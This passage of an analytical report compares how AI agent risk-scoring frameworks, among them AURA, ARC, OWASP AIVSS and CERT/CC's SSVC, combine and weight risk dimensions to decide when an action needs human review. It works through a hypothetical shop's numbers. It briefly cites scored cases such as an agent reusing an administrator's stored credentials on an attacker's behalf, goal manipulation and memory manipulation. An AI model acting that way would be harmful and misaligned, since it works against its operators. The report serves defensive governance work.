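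Satta Chiris and Mishra conclude that language models alone cannot evaluate risk reliably in most settings. AURA therefore asks a person for help when scores vary widely, contexts conflict or its memory holds few similar actions. But if the model never lists that a database is live, the remaining contexts can all agree on a low score, and AURA may not ask for help. AURA also stores past results and reuses them for an exact match, so a live migration whose description doesn't mention the environment could be given the score of an earlier test run.

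A missing fact can make the score too high or too low, depending on which fact it is and what the system assumes in its place. If the shop treats unlabelled databases as test copies, a live migration scores 1.0 and runs unattended. If it treats them as live, a harmless test scores 8.3 and is held for human review. Treating them as live is the better default because a mistake only delays the work by a few minutes, but too many false alarms can make reviewers careless. The shop can avoid most false alarms by having ordinary software look up every address in a command before the command runs, and by treating a database as live only if it is on the list of live systems or on no list at all. In the July case, this check would have found the live database's address in the field meant for a disposable database.

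## How separate scores are combined

The online shop's weighted sum is one of six combination rules that appear in published frameworks. The table applies all six to the shop's invented scores. R, B and D are an action's scores from 0 to 10 on reversibility, blast radius and data sensitivity. As before, an action goes ahead if its combined score is below 3, gets an automatic check from 3, and waits for a person from 7.

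| Rule | Formula | Read a record | Edit a file | Email a customer | Run a migration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.5R + 0.3B + 0.2D | 1.90, goes ahead | 1.60, goes ahead | 5.80, check | 8.30, person |
| Maximum | Highest of R, B and D | 8.00, person | 3.00, check | 9.00, person | 9.00, person |
| Multiplication | R × B × D ÷ 100 | 0.00, goes ahead | 0.03, goes ahead | 0.45, goes ahead | 5.76, check |
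| Gate | R ÷ 10 × (0.6B + 0.4D) | 0.00, goes ahead | 0.22, goes ahead | 2.34, goes ahead | 6.88, check |
| Share of headroom | R + (10 − R) × (0.6B + 0.4D) ÷ 10 | 3.80, check | 2.98, goes ahead | 9.26, person | 9.72, person |
| Decision tree | Three yes-or-no questions | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Check | Person |

In the gate and headroom rows, reversibility is applied separately, so the other two weights are rescaled to add up to 1.

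The same email goes ahead unchecked under two rules, gets an automatic check under two and waits for a person under two. Some of these differences are easy to fix by changing the thresholds, which the shop chose for a weighted average. A company that multiplied scores would set lower ones. But the order of the actions also differs between rules, and new thresholds cannot change that. Reading a record ranks above editing a file under the weighted average and below it under multiplication.

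### Weighted average

AURA, the framework of Satta Chiris and Mishra, uses a weighted average. It calls the total gamma (γ):

γ = Σ (dimension weight × dimension score)

normalised γ = 100 × γ ÷ Σ dimension weights

Each dimension score runs from 0 to 1 and is an average over contexts. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the result between 0 and 100, whatever the weights add up to. Multiplying the shop's totals by 10 puts them on this scale. Under AURA's sample thresholds of 30 and 60, the migration (83) goes to a person, the email (58) gets some safeguard, and the agent may read the record (19) and edit the file (16) on its own.

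Averaging always allows compensation, in which low scores on some dimensions offset a high score on another. Suppose the agent copies one customer's payment details into a shared internal folder. The action scores 10 for data sensitivity but only 1 for each of the other two dimensions, because staff can delete the copy and only one customer is affected. The total is 28 out of 100, which is low enough for automatic approval under AURA's sample thresholds.

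A dimension's weight limits how many points it can add to the total. A dimension with a weight of 0.2 can add at most 20 points, so even the worst possible score on it cannot trigger a safeguard alone. Reversibility, with a weight of 0.5, can add up to 50, but even that is not enough to send one of the shop's actions to a person, so no single dimension can do so.

AURA's measure of how unevenly risk is spread, which should reveal hidden high scores, is a weighted variance:

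variance = Σ weight × (score − average score)² ÷ Σ weights

The concentration measure is 200 times the square root of this variance. These are the values for the shop's actions, with one context per dimension:

| Action | Normalised γ | Variance | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a customer record | 19 | 0.095 | 62 |
| Edit a version-controlled file | 16 | 0.008 | 18 |
| Email a customer | 58 | 0.122 | 70 |
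| Run a migration on a production database | 83 | 0.002 | 9 |

The variance does separate the two actions with low totals. Editing the file is mildly risky in every respect, while reading the record is risky only because of the data involved. AURA's advice to review outliers would therefore apply to reading the record.

The variance check is only a partial fix, for three reasons. AURA gives no threshold for high variance. Its sample thresholds also allow any action scoring below 30 to be approved automatically, which conflicts with reviewing the outliers among those actions. Most seriously, the variance uses the same weights as the average, so a high score on a dimension with a small weight barely changes it. If physical safety had 1% of the weight and an action scored the maximum on it and zero on everything else, the total would be 1 and the concentration would be 20, close to the harmless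 file edit's 18.

Variance is also a poor measure of uncertainty, because scores can differ widely without any of them being uncertain. In the sign-up example, AURA reports a variance of 0.07 under the heading "uncertainty". Yet the shop can be quite sure that reading a record changes nothing, which gives a low score, and that the record contains personal data, which gives a high one.

A separate rule that overrides the average works better. AURA supports such rules through a safeguard called "meta-logic", and its example rule escalates an action if the legal risk is medium or the overall risk is high. The shop could similarly require a person to review any action that scores 9 or more for data sensitivity, whatever its overall score, so the copied payment details would be held for review.

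### Maximum

ARC uses what Liu and colleagues call a "critical dimension" approach. A user scores the agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions, and these rules set its tier:

- **High risk:** any dimension scores 3, or the agent is at the top level of autonomy on the five-level scale of Feng and colleagues.
- **Medium risk:** the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5.
- **Low risk:** every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.

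Their decision-support system, which works with regulated data, scores 17 across the twelve dimensions, an average of 1.42. That is below the 1.5 mark, but the system is still high risk because it scores 3 for data sensitivity, its only 3.

Liu and colleagues say that they kept the average to help separate low risk from medium, but it doesn't affect any agent's tier. The low tier requires a score of 1 on every dimension, which makes the average exactly 1, so any agent that qualifies already meets the condition that the average be below 1.5. Another rule raises agents at autonomy levels 3 and 4 to medium risk in "borderline" cases, but a tier that requires all 1s has no obvious borderline.

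The average is still useful as a description. The illustrative autonomous agent averages 2.33, and Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that its risk is broad, whereas the decision-support system has one specific problem. An organisation could deal with that problem by restricting access to regulated data, but this would not be enough for the autonomous agent.

The drawback of using the maximum is that scores cluster towards the top. Of ARC's seven illustrative agents, four are high risk, three are medium and none is low. One of the medium-risk agents is a coding tool that only suggests text for a programmer to accept or ignore. Elsewhere in the same paper, Liu and colleagues expect tools of this type to be low risk, but this one is rated medium because it scores 2 for remembering the current session and 2 for seeing confidential source code.

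When the highest score sets the tier, using more dimensions puts more agents in the top tier. If an agent had a 10% chance of scoring 3 on each dimension, independently of the others, 27% of agents would be in the top tier with three dimensions and 72% with twelve. Real dimensions overlap, so the actual effect is smaller, but adding a dimension can never lower an agent's tier.

Liu and colleagues write that "no amount of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk property", though they expect some readers to find ARC too restrictive. They acknowledge that heavy governance may discourage useful products, such as software that Britain's National Health Service uses to record consultations, which had high-risk features but greatly improved efficiency. But they argue that flagging a high-risk property early gives developers time to build safeguards, and that products that ignore governance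 won't survive once the rules become binding.

This is a good reason to make severe scores visible, but a weaker reason to treat everything in the top tier alike. ARC's controls for that tier include outside validation, continuous monitoring, regulatory reporting and sometimes board approval. If most of a company's agents need all of these, reviewers have less time for the worst ones. The shop would have the same problem with actions, since taking the maximum score gives a routine email the same 9 as a migration that affects every customer.

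### Multiplication and gates

The Cloud Security Alliance multiplies its four scores:

system risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

Multiplying scores makes sense when harm requires every factor at once. An expected loss is a probability times an amount because a mistake causes no loss if it never happens or does no damage. Harm doesn't require all three of the shop's dimensions. A leak can seriously harm one customer without exposing anyone else's data, yet the small blast radius cuts the product of the email's scores to 0.45 out of 10.

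Multiplying scores makes concentrated risks look smaller because, for a fixed sum, a product is largest when all the scores are equal. Take two hypothetical agents scored from 1 to 3 on the Cloud Security Alliance's four elements. One scores 2 on everything, for a product of 16. The other scores 3 on criticality and impact but 1 on autonomy and permission, for a product of 9. Both average 2. A company worried that several mild scores will hide a severe one would therefore make the problem worse by switching from averaging to multiplying.

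Weights also work differently when scores are multiplied. Doubling one element for every agent doubles every overall score and leaves the ranking unchanged. To make an element count more, a company has to raise it to a power, for example by squaring it.

*Recursive Governance* combines multiplication with addition. Narayanan and Nagaraj first consider a plain sum, in which an agent's impact (1 to 10) is multiplied by its autonomy (1 to 5) and its tool score is added. They reject this because the document indexer, with its 60 harmless tools, would score 32, close to the most dangerous agents. With the tool score capped at 20, they use this formula instead:

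risk = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool score

The maximum score is 38. Agents that score 28.5 or more are in the top tier, and those that score below 15.2 are in the lowest. The indexer's score falls to 9.2, which puts it in the lowest tier. Tools can add at most 8 points, so they cannot lift an agent out of the lowest tier on their own.

The cap prevents tools from dominating the score, but adding tools can still move an agent near a tier boundary into a higher tier. For example, an agent with an impact of 10, an autonomy of 4 and no tools on record scores 24, which puts it in the middle tier. Adding 23 read-only tools for internal data raises its score to 28.6 and puts it in the top tier. Narayanan and Nagaraj's description of the score as "provably immune to tool-count inflation" is therefore too strong.

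The multiplication in the formula causes a different problem. An agent with an impact of 9 whose every action needs approval scores 5.4 before tools are counted and at most 13.4 after, so it stays in the lowest tier, where agents need only basic checks of their outputs before they run. This is reasonable only if the people approving its actions reliably catch mistakes.

A gate is a more selective form of multiplication, in which one dimension multiplies the total of all the others. A zero on the gate makes the whole score zero, while a zero on another dimension does not. Xu and colleagues use irreversibility as the gate in their insurance formula because they reason that a fully reversible action cannot lead to a claim.

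A dimension is suitable as a gate only if it is necessary for every kind of harm the score is meant to cover. Reversibility fails this test for a shop that also worries about privacy. Reading one record scores zero because there is nothing to undo, and reading the entire customer database would score zero for the same reason. The shop could set a minimum for the gate, such as 0.2, so that the other scores always have some effect. It could also gate only the part of the score for damage to records and add the risk of disclosure separately.

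A gate still allows low scores on the other dimensions to compensate for a high score on the gate. A high gate score lets the other scores count in full but adds nothing to the total. The email scores 9 for reversibility, but its total is only 2.34 because it affects one person and contains moderately sensitive data.

### Share of the remaining headroom

OWASP's AIVSS starts with a flaw's CVSS score and fills part of the gap between that score and 10. The calculation has two steps:

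uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The sum of factors is the total of the agent's ten ratings. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has published a way to exploit it, and 0.50 if no method is known. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or no safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones.

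OWASP works through ten cases, all with a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation. The last column shows how the severity band changes.

| Case | CVSS | Sum of factors | Uplift | AIVSS | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 0.5 | 9.9 | Critical, unchanged |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 9.7 | High to critical |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 9.4 | High to critical |
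| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4 | 9.5 | 0.6 | 10.0 | Critical, unchanged |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 1.9 | 9.3 | High to critical |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 3.1 | 8.9 | Medium to high |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 | 7.5 | 2.3 | 9.2 | Medium to critical |
| Supply chain risk | 9.3 | 6.5 | 0.4 | 9.7 | Critical, unchanged |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 8.3 | Medium to high |
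| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 7.1 | Low to high |

The formula keeps the total at or below 10 and, without mitigation, at or above the CVSS score. But this makes the same fact about an agent count much more for minor flaws than for serious ones. Raising one factor from 0 to 1 adds 0.77 points to a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1, but only 0.06 to a flaw with a score of 9.4. Giving an agent full autonomy would therefore hardly change the score of its most serious flaws, where autonomy may matter most.

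The ten CVSS scores span 7.3 points, and the ten final scores only 2.9. Seven cases end up critical, compared with three before, and none is below high. The uplift mostly preserves the order of the flaws in these cases, although OWASP says it can "significantly reshuffle" it. The only reversal is between cascading failures and identity impersonation, which finish at 9.4 and 9.3. OWASP advises treating two scores in the same band as equivalent, so a security team with these ten flaws would learn more about which to fix first from the CVSS scores than from the AIVSS bands.

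The cases are OWASP's illustrations of its own top ten risks, so they may be worse than the flaws a company usually finds. Even so, the formula raises scores sharply whenever the agent is capable. Three of the ten cases have a factor sum of 7.5, which would raise a trivial flaw from a CVSS score of 0.5 to 7.4, a high rating. The formula adds the most points to the flaws that do the least damage, whereas a true "force multiplier" would keep their scores low.

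Mitigation lowers the score. The formula multiplies the whole score by 0.67 when mitigation is strong, so no flaw with strong mitigation can score above 6.7, which is medium. Partial mitigation caps the score at 8.3, so a flaw with even partial mitigation is never rated critical. In OWASP's example of critical systems, false data leads an agent to shut down a city's water supply. That case scores 9.2 without mitigation and 6.1 with strong mitigation.

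A large reduction is defensible if the safeguard works, and OWASP reserves "strong" for tested safeguards that hold up in real conditions. But the same reduction applies no matter how bad the consequences would be if the safeguard failed. It also takes the score well below the CVSS value that OWASP calls the floor. With strong mitigation, the tool misuse case scores 6.6, although its CVSS score is 9.4.

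### Arithmetic on ordinal scales

Most of these rules treat scores as quantities, but many of the scores are only ranks. For example, ARC numbers its reversibility levels 1 (fully reversible), 2 (partially reversible) and 3 (irreversible). This scale is ordinal, meaning that the numbers give the order of the levels but don't show that going from 1 to 2 is as serious as going from 2 to 3. Numbering them 1, 2 and 5 would describe the same order equally well.

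The choice of numbers can change the result of an average. Suppose two agents have these levels on three dimensions:

| Agent | Levels | Average with 1, 2, 3 | Average with 1, 2, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Top, bottom, bottom | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| B | Middle, middle, middle | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Agent B looks riskier under the first numbering and agent A under the second, though nothing about either agent has changed. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them doesn't fix this. With the first numbering, the product is 3 for agent A and 8 for agent B, but if the top level counted as 10, agent A's product would be 10, higher than agent B's.

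Taking the maximum avoids this problem, because the highest level stays the highest under any numbering that preserves the order. But levels must be comparable across dimensions, so that a 3 for memory is about as serious as a 3 for reversibility. ARC assumes this when it lets either dimension put an agent in the top tier.

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, so the step from 5.0 to 6.0 need not mean the same change in real harm as the step from 9.0 to 10.0. It therefore tells users to rely on the bands, ignore small differences within them, and not average scores. Yet the AIVSS formula itself averages ordinal values when it adds up ten factors, each with three ordered levels, and divides the sum by 10.

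Three of OWASP's ten cases change band when the middle level, "limited", is given a value of 0.25 or 0.75 instead of 0.5. At 0.25, critical systems interaction falls from 9.2 to 8.9 and is no longer critical, and goal manipulation falls from 7.1 to 6.9 and is no longer high. At 0.75, memory manipulation rises from 8.9 to 9.2 and becomes critical. The bands of these three cases therefore depend on the assumption that "limited" is halfway between "none" and "full". A company can run the same test on its own scores and look more closely at any decision that changes.

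OWASP advises users to act on the difference between 6.8 and 7.2, which crosses from medium to high, but to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equal. A further difficulty with this advice is that it treats 7.0 and 8.9 as equal but 6.9 and 7.0 as different. *Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities*, from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws, explains why such cut-offs are fragile. The designers of CVSS meant scores to be accurate to within half a point, so a flaw scored at 8.9 has roughly a 60% chance of being high and a 40% chance of being critical.

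Safety engineers debated how to combine separate scores long before AI agents existed. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examines the tables that many organisations use to turn a frequency category and a severity category into a priority. It shows that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for instance under 10%. A matrix can also give very different risks the same rating, or rate the smaller of two risks higher.

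An invented example shows how the last error happens. A company rates a chance of failure below 10% as low and one from 10% to 50% as medium, and it rates losses from $10,000 to $100,000 as medium. One action has a 9% chance of losing $90,000, an expected loss of $8,100. Another has an 11% chance of losing $11,000, an expected loss of $1,210. Both losses are medium, but only the second action has a medium chance of failure, so the matrix gives it the higher rating even though its expected loss is less than a sixth as large.

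Cox found that risk matrices can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random, when frequency and severity are negatively correlated. In that case, frequent hazards are mild and rare ones are severe. Agents' actions may well follow this pattern. The shop's agent reads records all day and runs a migration perhaps once a month, so a score that combined frequency and severity categories could easily rank the two actions in the wrong order.

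*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), which builds on Cox's work, concludes that organisations should replace ordinal categories with real quantities, such as probabilities and ranges of losses. This is practical for some actions, since a shop with records of past refunds can estimate what a mistaken payment costs. It is much harder to put numbers on a leaked home address or an agent that has been running for a week. CERT/CC accepts that numbers are useful when data exist and people agree on how to measure, but argues that decisions about software flaws meet neither condition, so it drops the arithmetic.

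### Decision trees

CERT/CC's alternative is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). An analyst answers a few questions about a flaw by choosing from short lists of categories, and a decision tree gives a decision for each combination of answers. CERT/CC's *Decision Trees* explains that such a tree contains the same information as a table with one row per combination, typically 30 to 100 rows. SSVC doesn't assign numbers to the categories or use weights.

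The version that CISA (2022) published for US government bodies and critical infrastructure has four questions:

- **Exploitation:** is there no known method of attack, a public proof of concept, or an active attack?
- **Automatable:** can an attacker reliably automate the attack?
- **Technical impact:** does the attacker get partial or total control of the affected component?
- **Mission and well-being:** is the effect on essential functions and the public low, medium or high?

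These give 36 combinations, each of which leads to one of four outcomes. Eighteen lead to "Track", which means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and four lead to "Track*", which adds closer monitoring. Ten lead to "Attend", which calls for supervisors' attention and a faster fix. The other four lead to "Act", which calls for senior leaders' attention and a fix as soon as possible. All four Act combinations require an active attack, so a flaw that nobody is exploiting never gets top priority, however much damage it could do.

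A table can express judgements that no set of weights can. Two pairs of rows from CISA's table show this:

| Exploitation | Mission and well-being | Total control, not automatable | Partial control, automatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None known | High | Track* | Attend |
| Public proof of concept | Medium | Track* | Track |

Being automatable raises the priority more than total control does in the first row, but less in the second. A weighted sum adds a fixed amount for each property, so no choice of weights and thresholds could produce both rows. But the guide doesn't give reasons for individual rows, so a reader cannot tell whether the difference reflects careful judgement or an inconsistency that a formula would have prevented.

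The shop could build a much smaller tree from three yes-or-no questions:

| Can staff fully undo it? | Does it affect many customers? | Does it involve personal data? | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Go ahead | Edit a version-controlled file |
| Yes | No | Yes | Go ahead | Read a customer record |
| Yes | Yes | No | Automatic check | Change prices from midnight |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Person | Read the whole customer database |
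| No | No | No | Automatic check | Permanently delete one draft |
| No | No | Yes | Automatic check | Email a customer |
| No | Yes | No | Person | Announce a sale to the press |
| No | Yes | Yes | Person | Run a migration on a production database |

Here "fully undo" includes actions that change nothing. The tree refers a bulk read of customer data to a person, while the gate would have given it a score of zero. Personal data changes the result in only one of the four pairs of rows, when the action is reversible and affects many customers. The shop's managers can see this in the table, and they can change that row without affecting any other. In a weighted average, changing one weight changes the total for every action that scores above zero on that dimension.

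CERT/CC's *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance* recommends that organisations with different appetites for risk keep the same questions and definitions and change only the decision in each row of the decision table. Two teams can then discuss exactly where they disagree. CERT/CC has found that the easiest way to raise a question is to name the row, as in "I'm unsure about row 16".

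The main drawback of a decision tree is that it grows quickly. With three levels per dimension, a tree would need 27 rows for the shop's three dimensions, 59,049 for the ten factors in AIVSS, and 531,441 for ARC's twelve dimensions. CERT/CC suggests that a tree with four outcomes may be too big beyond about 60 rows, because analysts collect details that rarely affect the decision. An early SSVC tree with four outcomes had 225 rows.

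A decision tree can be kept small by removing questions that make no difference or by combining several questions into one. To find questions to remove, CERT/CC randomly shuffles the answers to one question and measures how much the decisions change. If they don't change at all, the question can be removed. CISA combines its ratings for essential functions and public well-being in a nine-cell table before they enter the main tree. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* rates safety by the most serious of several kinds of harm, including physical, environmental and financial, so it uses the maximum inside a decision tree.

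Decision trees avoid arithmetic on ordinal scales, but they share the other weaknesses that Cox found in risk matrices. Their categories still group very different cases together. The shop's tree, for example, treats an email that confirms a delivery date the same as one that reveals a medical condition. Borderline answers still depend on the analyst. CISA offers no "unknown" option, so an analyst who lacks information has to assume the most reasonable answer, and the resulting decision does not show that it rests on an assumption.

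Scores can also feed into decision trees. OWASP is developing an SSVC method for agents to accompany AIVSS, in which a decision tree would turn severity bands into decisions suited to each organisation. Whether this improves on either method alone will depend partly on how well the bands separate flaws. Seven of OWASP's ten cases would be rated critical, and if most flaws in capable agents are too, priorities will depend almost entirely on the tree's other questions.

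## What a weight means and where published weights come from

In a weighted sum, a weight is an exchange rate between scales. The online shop scores reversibility and data sensitivity from 0 (harmless) to 10 (worst) and gives them weights of 0.5 and 0.2. Going from 0 to 10 on reversibility therefore adds 5 points to an action's total, while the same change on data sensitivity adds 2. A 1-point increase in the reversibility score counts as much as a 2.5-point increase in the data sensitivity score.

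This exchange rate has no meaning until someone defines the best and worst outcomes on each scale. Suppose a manager says that privacy matters twice as much as reversibility. That is probably wrong if the worst case for privacy is a leaked name and address and the worst case for reversibility is the permanent loss of every order. It may give privacy far too little weight if the worst cases are a leaked medical history and an hour of repair work. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), a standard textbook on decisions with several aims, explains that the weight of an aim depends on the range of outcomes under consideration, so a larger weight doesn't by itself mean that the aim is more important.

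For the same reason, a company that widens a scale has to change that scale's weight. Suppose the shop gives one point of blast radius for every 100 customers affected, so the scale ends at 1,000 customers. The agent might show a wrong price to 1,000 customers, which staff can soon correct (2 for reversibility, 10 for blast radius, 0 for data sensitivity). Or it might permanently delete one customer's wish list (7, 0 and 1). The shop then grows and extends the scale to 2,000 customers.

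| Action | Scale ends at 1,000, weight 0.3 | Scale ends at 2,000, weight 0.3 | Scale ends at 2,000, weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a wrong price to 1,000 customers | 4.0, check | 2.5, goes ahead | 4.0, check |
| Permanently delete one wish list | 3.7, check | 3.7, check | 3.7, check |

With the old weight, the pricing mistake now scores below the deletion and goes ahead unchecked, although neither action has changed. Doubling the weight restores the old exchange rate, because a full step now covers twice as many customers. The three weights then add up to 1.3. If the shop rescales them to add up to 1, it must also divide its thresholds by 1.3.

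### Swing weighting

Swing weighting is a way to choose weights that accounts for the ends of the scales. The shop's managers imagine an action at the harmless end of every scale and pick the one dimension they would least want to swing to its worst level. They give that swing 100 points and rate the other swings against it. They might give 100 to losing data for good instead of restoring it at once, 60 to affecting every customer instead of one, and 40 to handling payment card numbers instead of public information. Dividing each figure by the total of 200 gives the shop's weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

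The managers can then test the weights on pairs of actions. Permanently deleting one public product review scores 10 for reversibility and 0 for everything else, a weighted total of 5.0. Reading the whole customer database, including card numbers, scores 0 for reversibility and 10 for the other two dimensions, also a total of 5.0. Few managers would call these actions equally risky, so the managers should reconsider the ratings.

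New weights might not be enough, however, because how much one dimension matters can depend on the others. Permanence matters far more when the agent deletes the only copy of the accounts than when it deletes a trivial review. Keeney and Raiffa showed that adding scores is valid only if the trade-off between any two dimensions stays the same whatever the levels of the others. If it doesn't, no set of weights will rank every action correctly.

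Experts can avoid the problem by judging whole combinations, as in a decision tree. Version 0.5 of OWASP's AIVSS describes how CVSS does this. Experts judged the severity of groups of similar flaws and recorded a score for each group in a table. The calculator looks up the group's score and subtracts a little if the flaw is milder than the worst one in the group. No property has a fixed weight under this method.

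### Weights chosen by a framework's designers

Most published weights for agents come from the framework's designers. They are easier to question when expressed as exchange rates. In *Recursive Governance*, for example, Narayanan and Nagaraj give a tool 0.5 points if it only reads internal data, 1 if it only reads from an outside service, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes and 5 if it makes irreversible ones. A wire transfer tool then counts as much as ten internal dashboards, which may be reasonable, but it also counts only as much as two tools that write drafts.

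Satta Chiris and Mishra describe two simple ways to set weights in AURA. Equal weighting gives every dimension the same weight, while frequency weighting makes a dimension's weight proportional to the number of contexts in which it applies. Suppose privacy applies in three contexts and averages 0.3, while reversibility applies in one and scores 1.0. Equal weights give a total of 65 out of 100, which is high enough to send the action to a person. Frequency weights give about 48, which is too low. The number of contexts is a poor guide to importance because a danger that arises in only one context can still be the worst one, and because the number depends on how finely the language model divides up the situation.

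They say their example split of 50% for core dimensions, 40% for the field and 10% for the particular action lets an assessment reflect both universal principles and the details of a situation. That is a reason to include all three groups, but it doesn't favour 50, 40 and 10 over, say, 30, 30 and 40. The split also doesn't determine the weight of a single dimension. If five core dimensions shared their 50% equally, each would get 10%, while a lone field dimension would get the full 40%.

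SkillVetBench explains its weights in more detail. Hossain and colleagues score a skill from 0 to 3 on five dimensions. They give a weight of 2 to how easily text can redirect the skill, its blast radius, and how much more dangerous it becomes in combination with other skills, because they say code scanners are worst at detecting these three. Data sensitivity and irreversibility get 1.5 because they overlap with CVSS, according to the paper. Hossain and colleagues call the weights "a design choice, not a fitted parameter".

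The companion paper, *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026), uses the same weights but justifies them differently. It gives data sensitivity and irreversibility less weight on the grounds that they make an attack worse but don't give an attacker a way in. By that reasoning, blast radius should get less weight too, since it mostly measures how far harm spreads. The overlap with CVSS is a better reason, but it applies only when people read the two scores side by side. Neither reason determines the size of the difference, which is small. A dimension weighted 2 gets 22% of the total weight, and one weighted 1.5 gets 17%, compared with 20% under equal weights.

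*CORTEX* (2025), a scoring framework for AI systems, gives 35% of the weight to a severity measure based on likelihood and impact, and 10% or 15% to each of five other components. To allow for uncertainty, its simulation draws 1,000 random samples of the inputs for each type of vulnerability. The score for one type, about 0.51, had a standard deviation of only 0.013. But the weights stayed fixed, so this stability doesn't show whether other reasonable weights would change the results.

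### Equal weights as a choice

The effect of equal weights depends on how the list of dimensions is divided, so they are less neutral than they look. Splitting a dimension in two raises its share of the total weight, as adding a near-copy of it would. If the shop weighted its three dimensions equally and then split data sensitivity into "personal data" and "credentials", keeping all the weights equal, data's share would rise from a third to half.

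Something similar happened in AIVSS. In version 0.5, OWASP sorted ten equally weighted factors into four themes. Three of the factors (autonomy, planning and self-modification) came under agency, so agency made up 30% of the agent's score. Version 0.8 replaces the planning factor with one for natural language. Under the old grouping, agency's share is now 20%, even though the factors are still equally weighted.

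A company can limit this effect by dividing the weight between broad groups first and then within each group, as in AURA's split. Splitting a core dimension then takes weight only from other core dimensions. The company still has to decide how much weight to give each group.

### How the weights in AIVSS changed

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* was a forerunner of the current method for agents. The table compares its weights with those in the two later versions.

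| | Forerunner | Version 0.5 | Version 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main formula | 0.3 × flaw + 0.5 × AI-specific risks + 0.2 × impact | Average of the CVSS score and the agent's score | CVSS score plus part of the gap up to 10 |
| Stated reason | AI-specific risks deserve more weight | The flaw and the agent matter equally, and a simple average is transparent | The agent's abilities amplify the flaw |
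| If no attack is known | 0.90, which the worked example averages with two other values | Whole score × 0.91, as a suggestion | Agent's contribution × 0.50 |
| Mitigation | From × 1.0 if strong to × 1.5 if weak | None in the main formula | From × 0.67 if strong to × 1.00 if weak |

The forerunner shows what can go wrong when designers choose weights without checking the ranges of the scores. Its AI-specific part multiplies nine ratings between 0 and 1, so the result is usually tiny. These are the printed values from OWASP's worked example:

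| Part | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw | 0.3 | 0.098 | 0.029 |
| AI-specific risks | 0.5 | 0.095 | 0.048 |
| Impact | 0.2 | 0.543 | 0.109 |

Impact has the smallest weight but contributes more than half of the sum. After the remaining adjustments, OWASP prints a final score of 0.323 out of 10, although the printed values give about 0.25. Either result is "low", despite weak mitigation and mostly high ratings. A flaw with the worst possible rating on everything would score below 2, so the formula can never give a rating above low. OWASP told users to adjust the weights, but no weights that add up to 1 would fix this.

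In version 0.5, one fully present agent factor counts as much as one CVSS point. OWASP says it chose equal weights deliberately, to avoid complex and opaque ones. Any weights that add up to 1 keep an average between 0 and 10, so OWASP's observation that an average stays in that range is not an argument for equal weights.

Averaging can make a flaw seem less dangerous because an agent is involved. In one of OWASP's own examples, an agent has kept an administrator's credentials from an earlier session and uses them for an attacker. The flaw scores 8.7 on CVSS, but averaging lowers the score to 7.6. The table applies both formulas to the inputs from version 0.5.

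| Case | CVSS | Sum of agent factors | Version 0.5 formula | Version 0.8 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 8.5 | 8.7, high | 9.9, critical |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.6, high | 9.6, critical |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 7.5 | 7.1, high | 9.2, critical |

Version 0.8 treats the CVSS score as a floor, so the agent can't lower it. OWASP justifies this with its example of the database flaw in an agent that can email what it finds to a competitor. The example supports having a floor, but not how much each factor adds above it. The exchange rate is also no longer fixed, because a factor now adds more to a mild flaw than to a severe one.

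Results from the two versions aren't comparable, yet both remain in use. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. In August, *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of an agent payment protocol, still used the average from version 0.5, with a mitigation factor added. It gives one threat a CVSS score of 8.9 and an AIVSS score of 6.3. Under version 0.8, that threat would score at least 8.9 before any reduction for mitigation.

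OWASP is unusually open about the 0.67 multiplier for strong mitigation in version 0.8. It calls the value "a provisional anchor" that came from consensus among the designers, and plans to calibrate it with data from real deployments. It argues for a minimum because no safeguard can remove all the risk from an unpredictable agent, which rules out zero but would support 0.5 or 0.8 equally well. The value may have been carried over from the forerunner, whose multipliers of 1.0 and 1.5 have the same ratio, though this could be a coincidence. The exact value matters because at 0.71 the tool misuse case would score 7.0 with strong mitigation and stay high instead of falling to medium.

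In a December 2025 survey, OWASP also asked contributors to rank its ten core risks by severity. This is a form of structured elicitation, but it produced a ranking of risks, not weights for the ten factors. Contributors ranked goal manipulation near the top and cascading failures near the bottom, but in the worked cases of version 0.8, goal manipulation has the lowest score, 7.1, and cascading failures score 9.4. The survey gives little support to the scores, although the comparison isn't exact because each worked case describes one scenario and the contributors were judging whole categories.

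The contributors' average ratings spanned at most 31% of the available range. OWASP takes this narrow spread as support for a "weighted, multi-factor scoring approach", but similar ratings of the risks are a weak argument for unequal weights, and version 0.8 weights its ten factors equally.

### Weights from organisations, models and incidents

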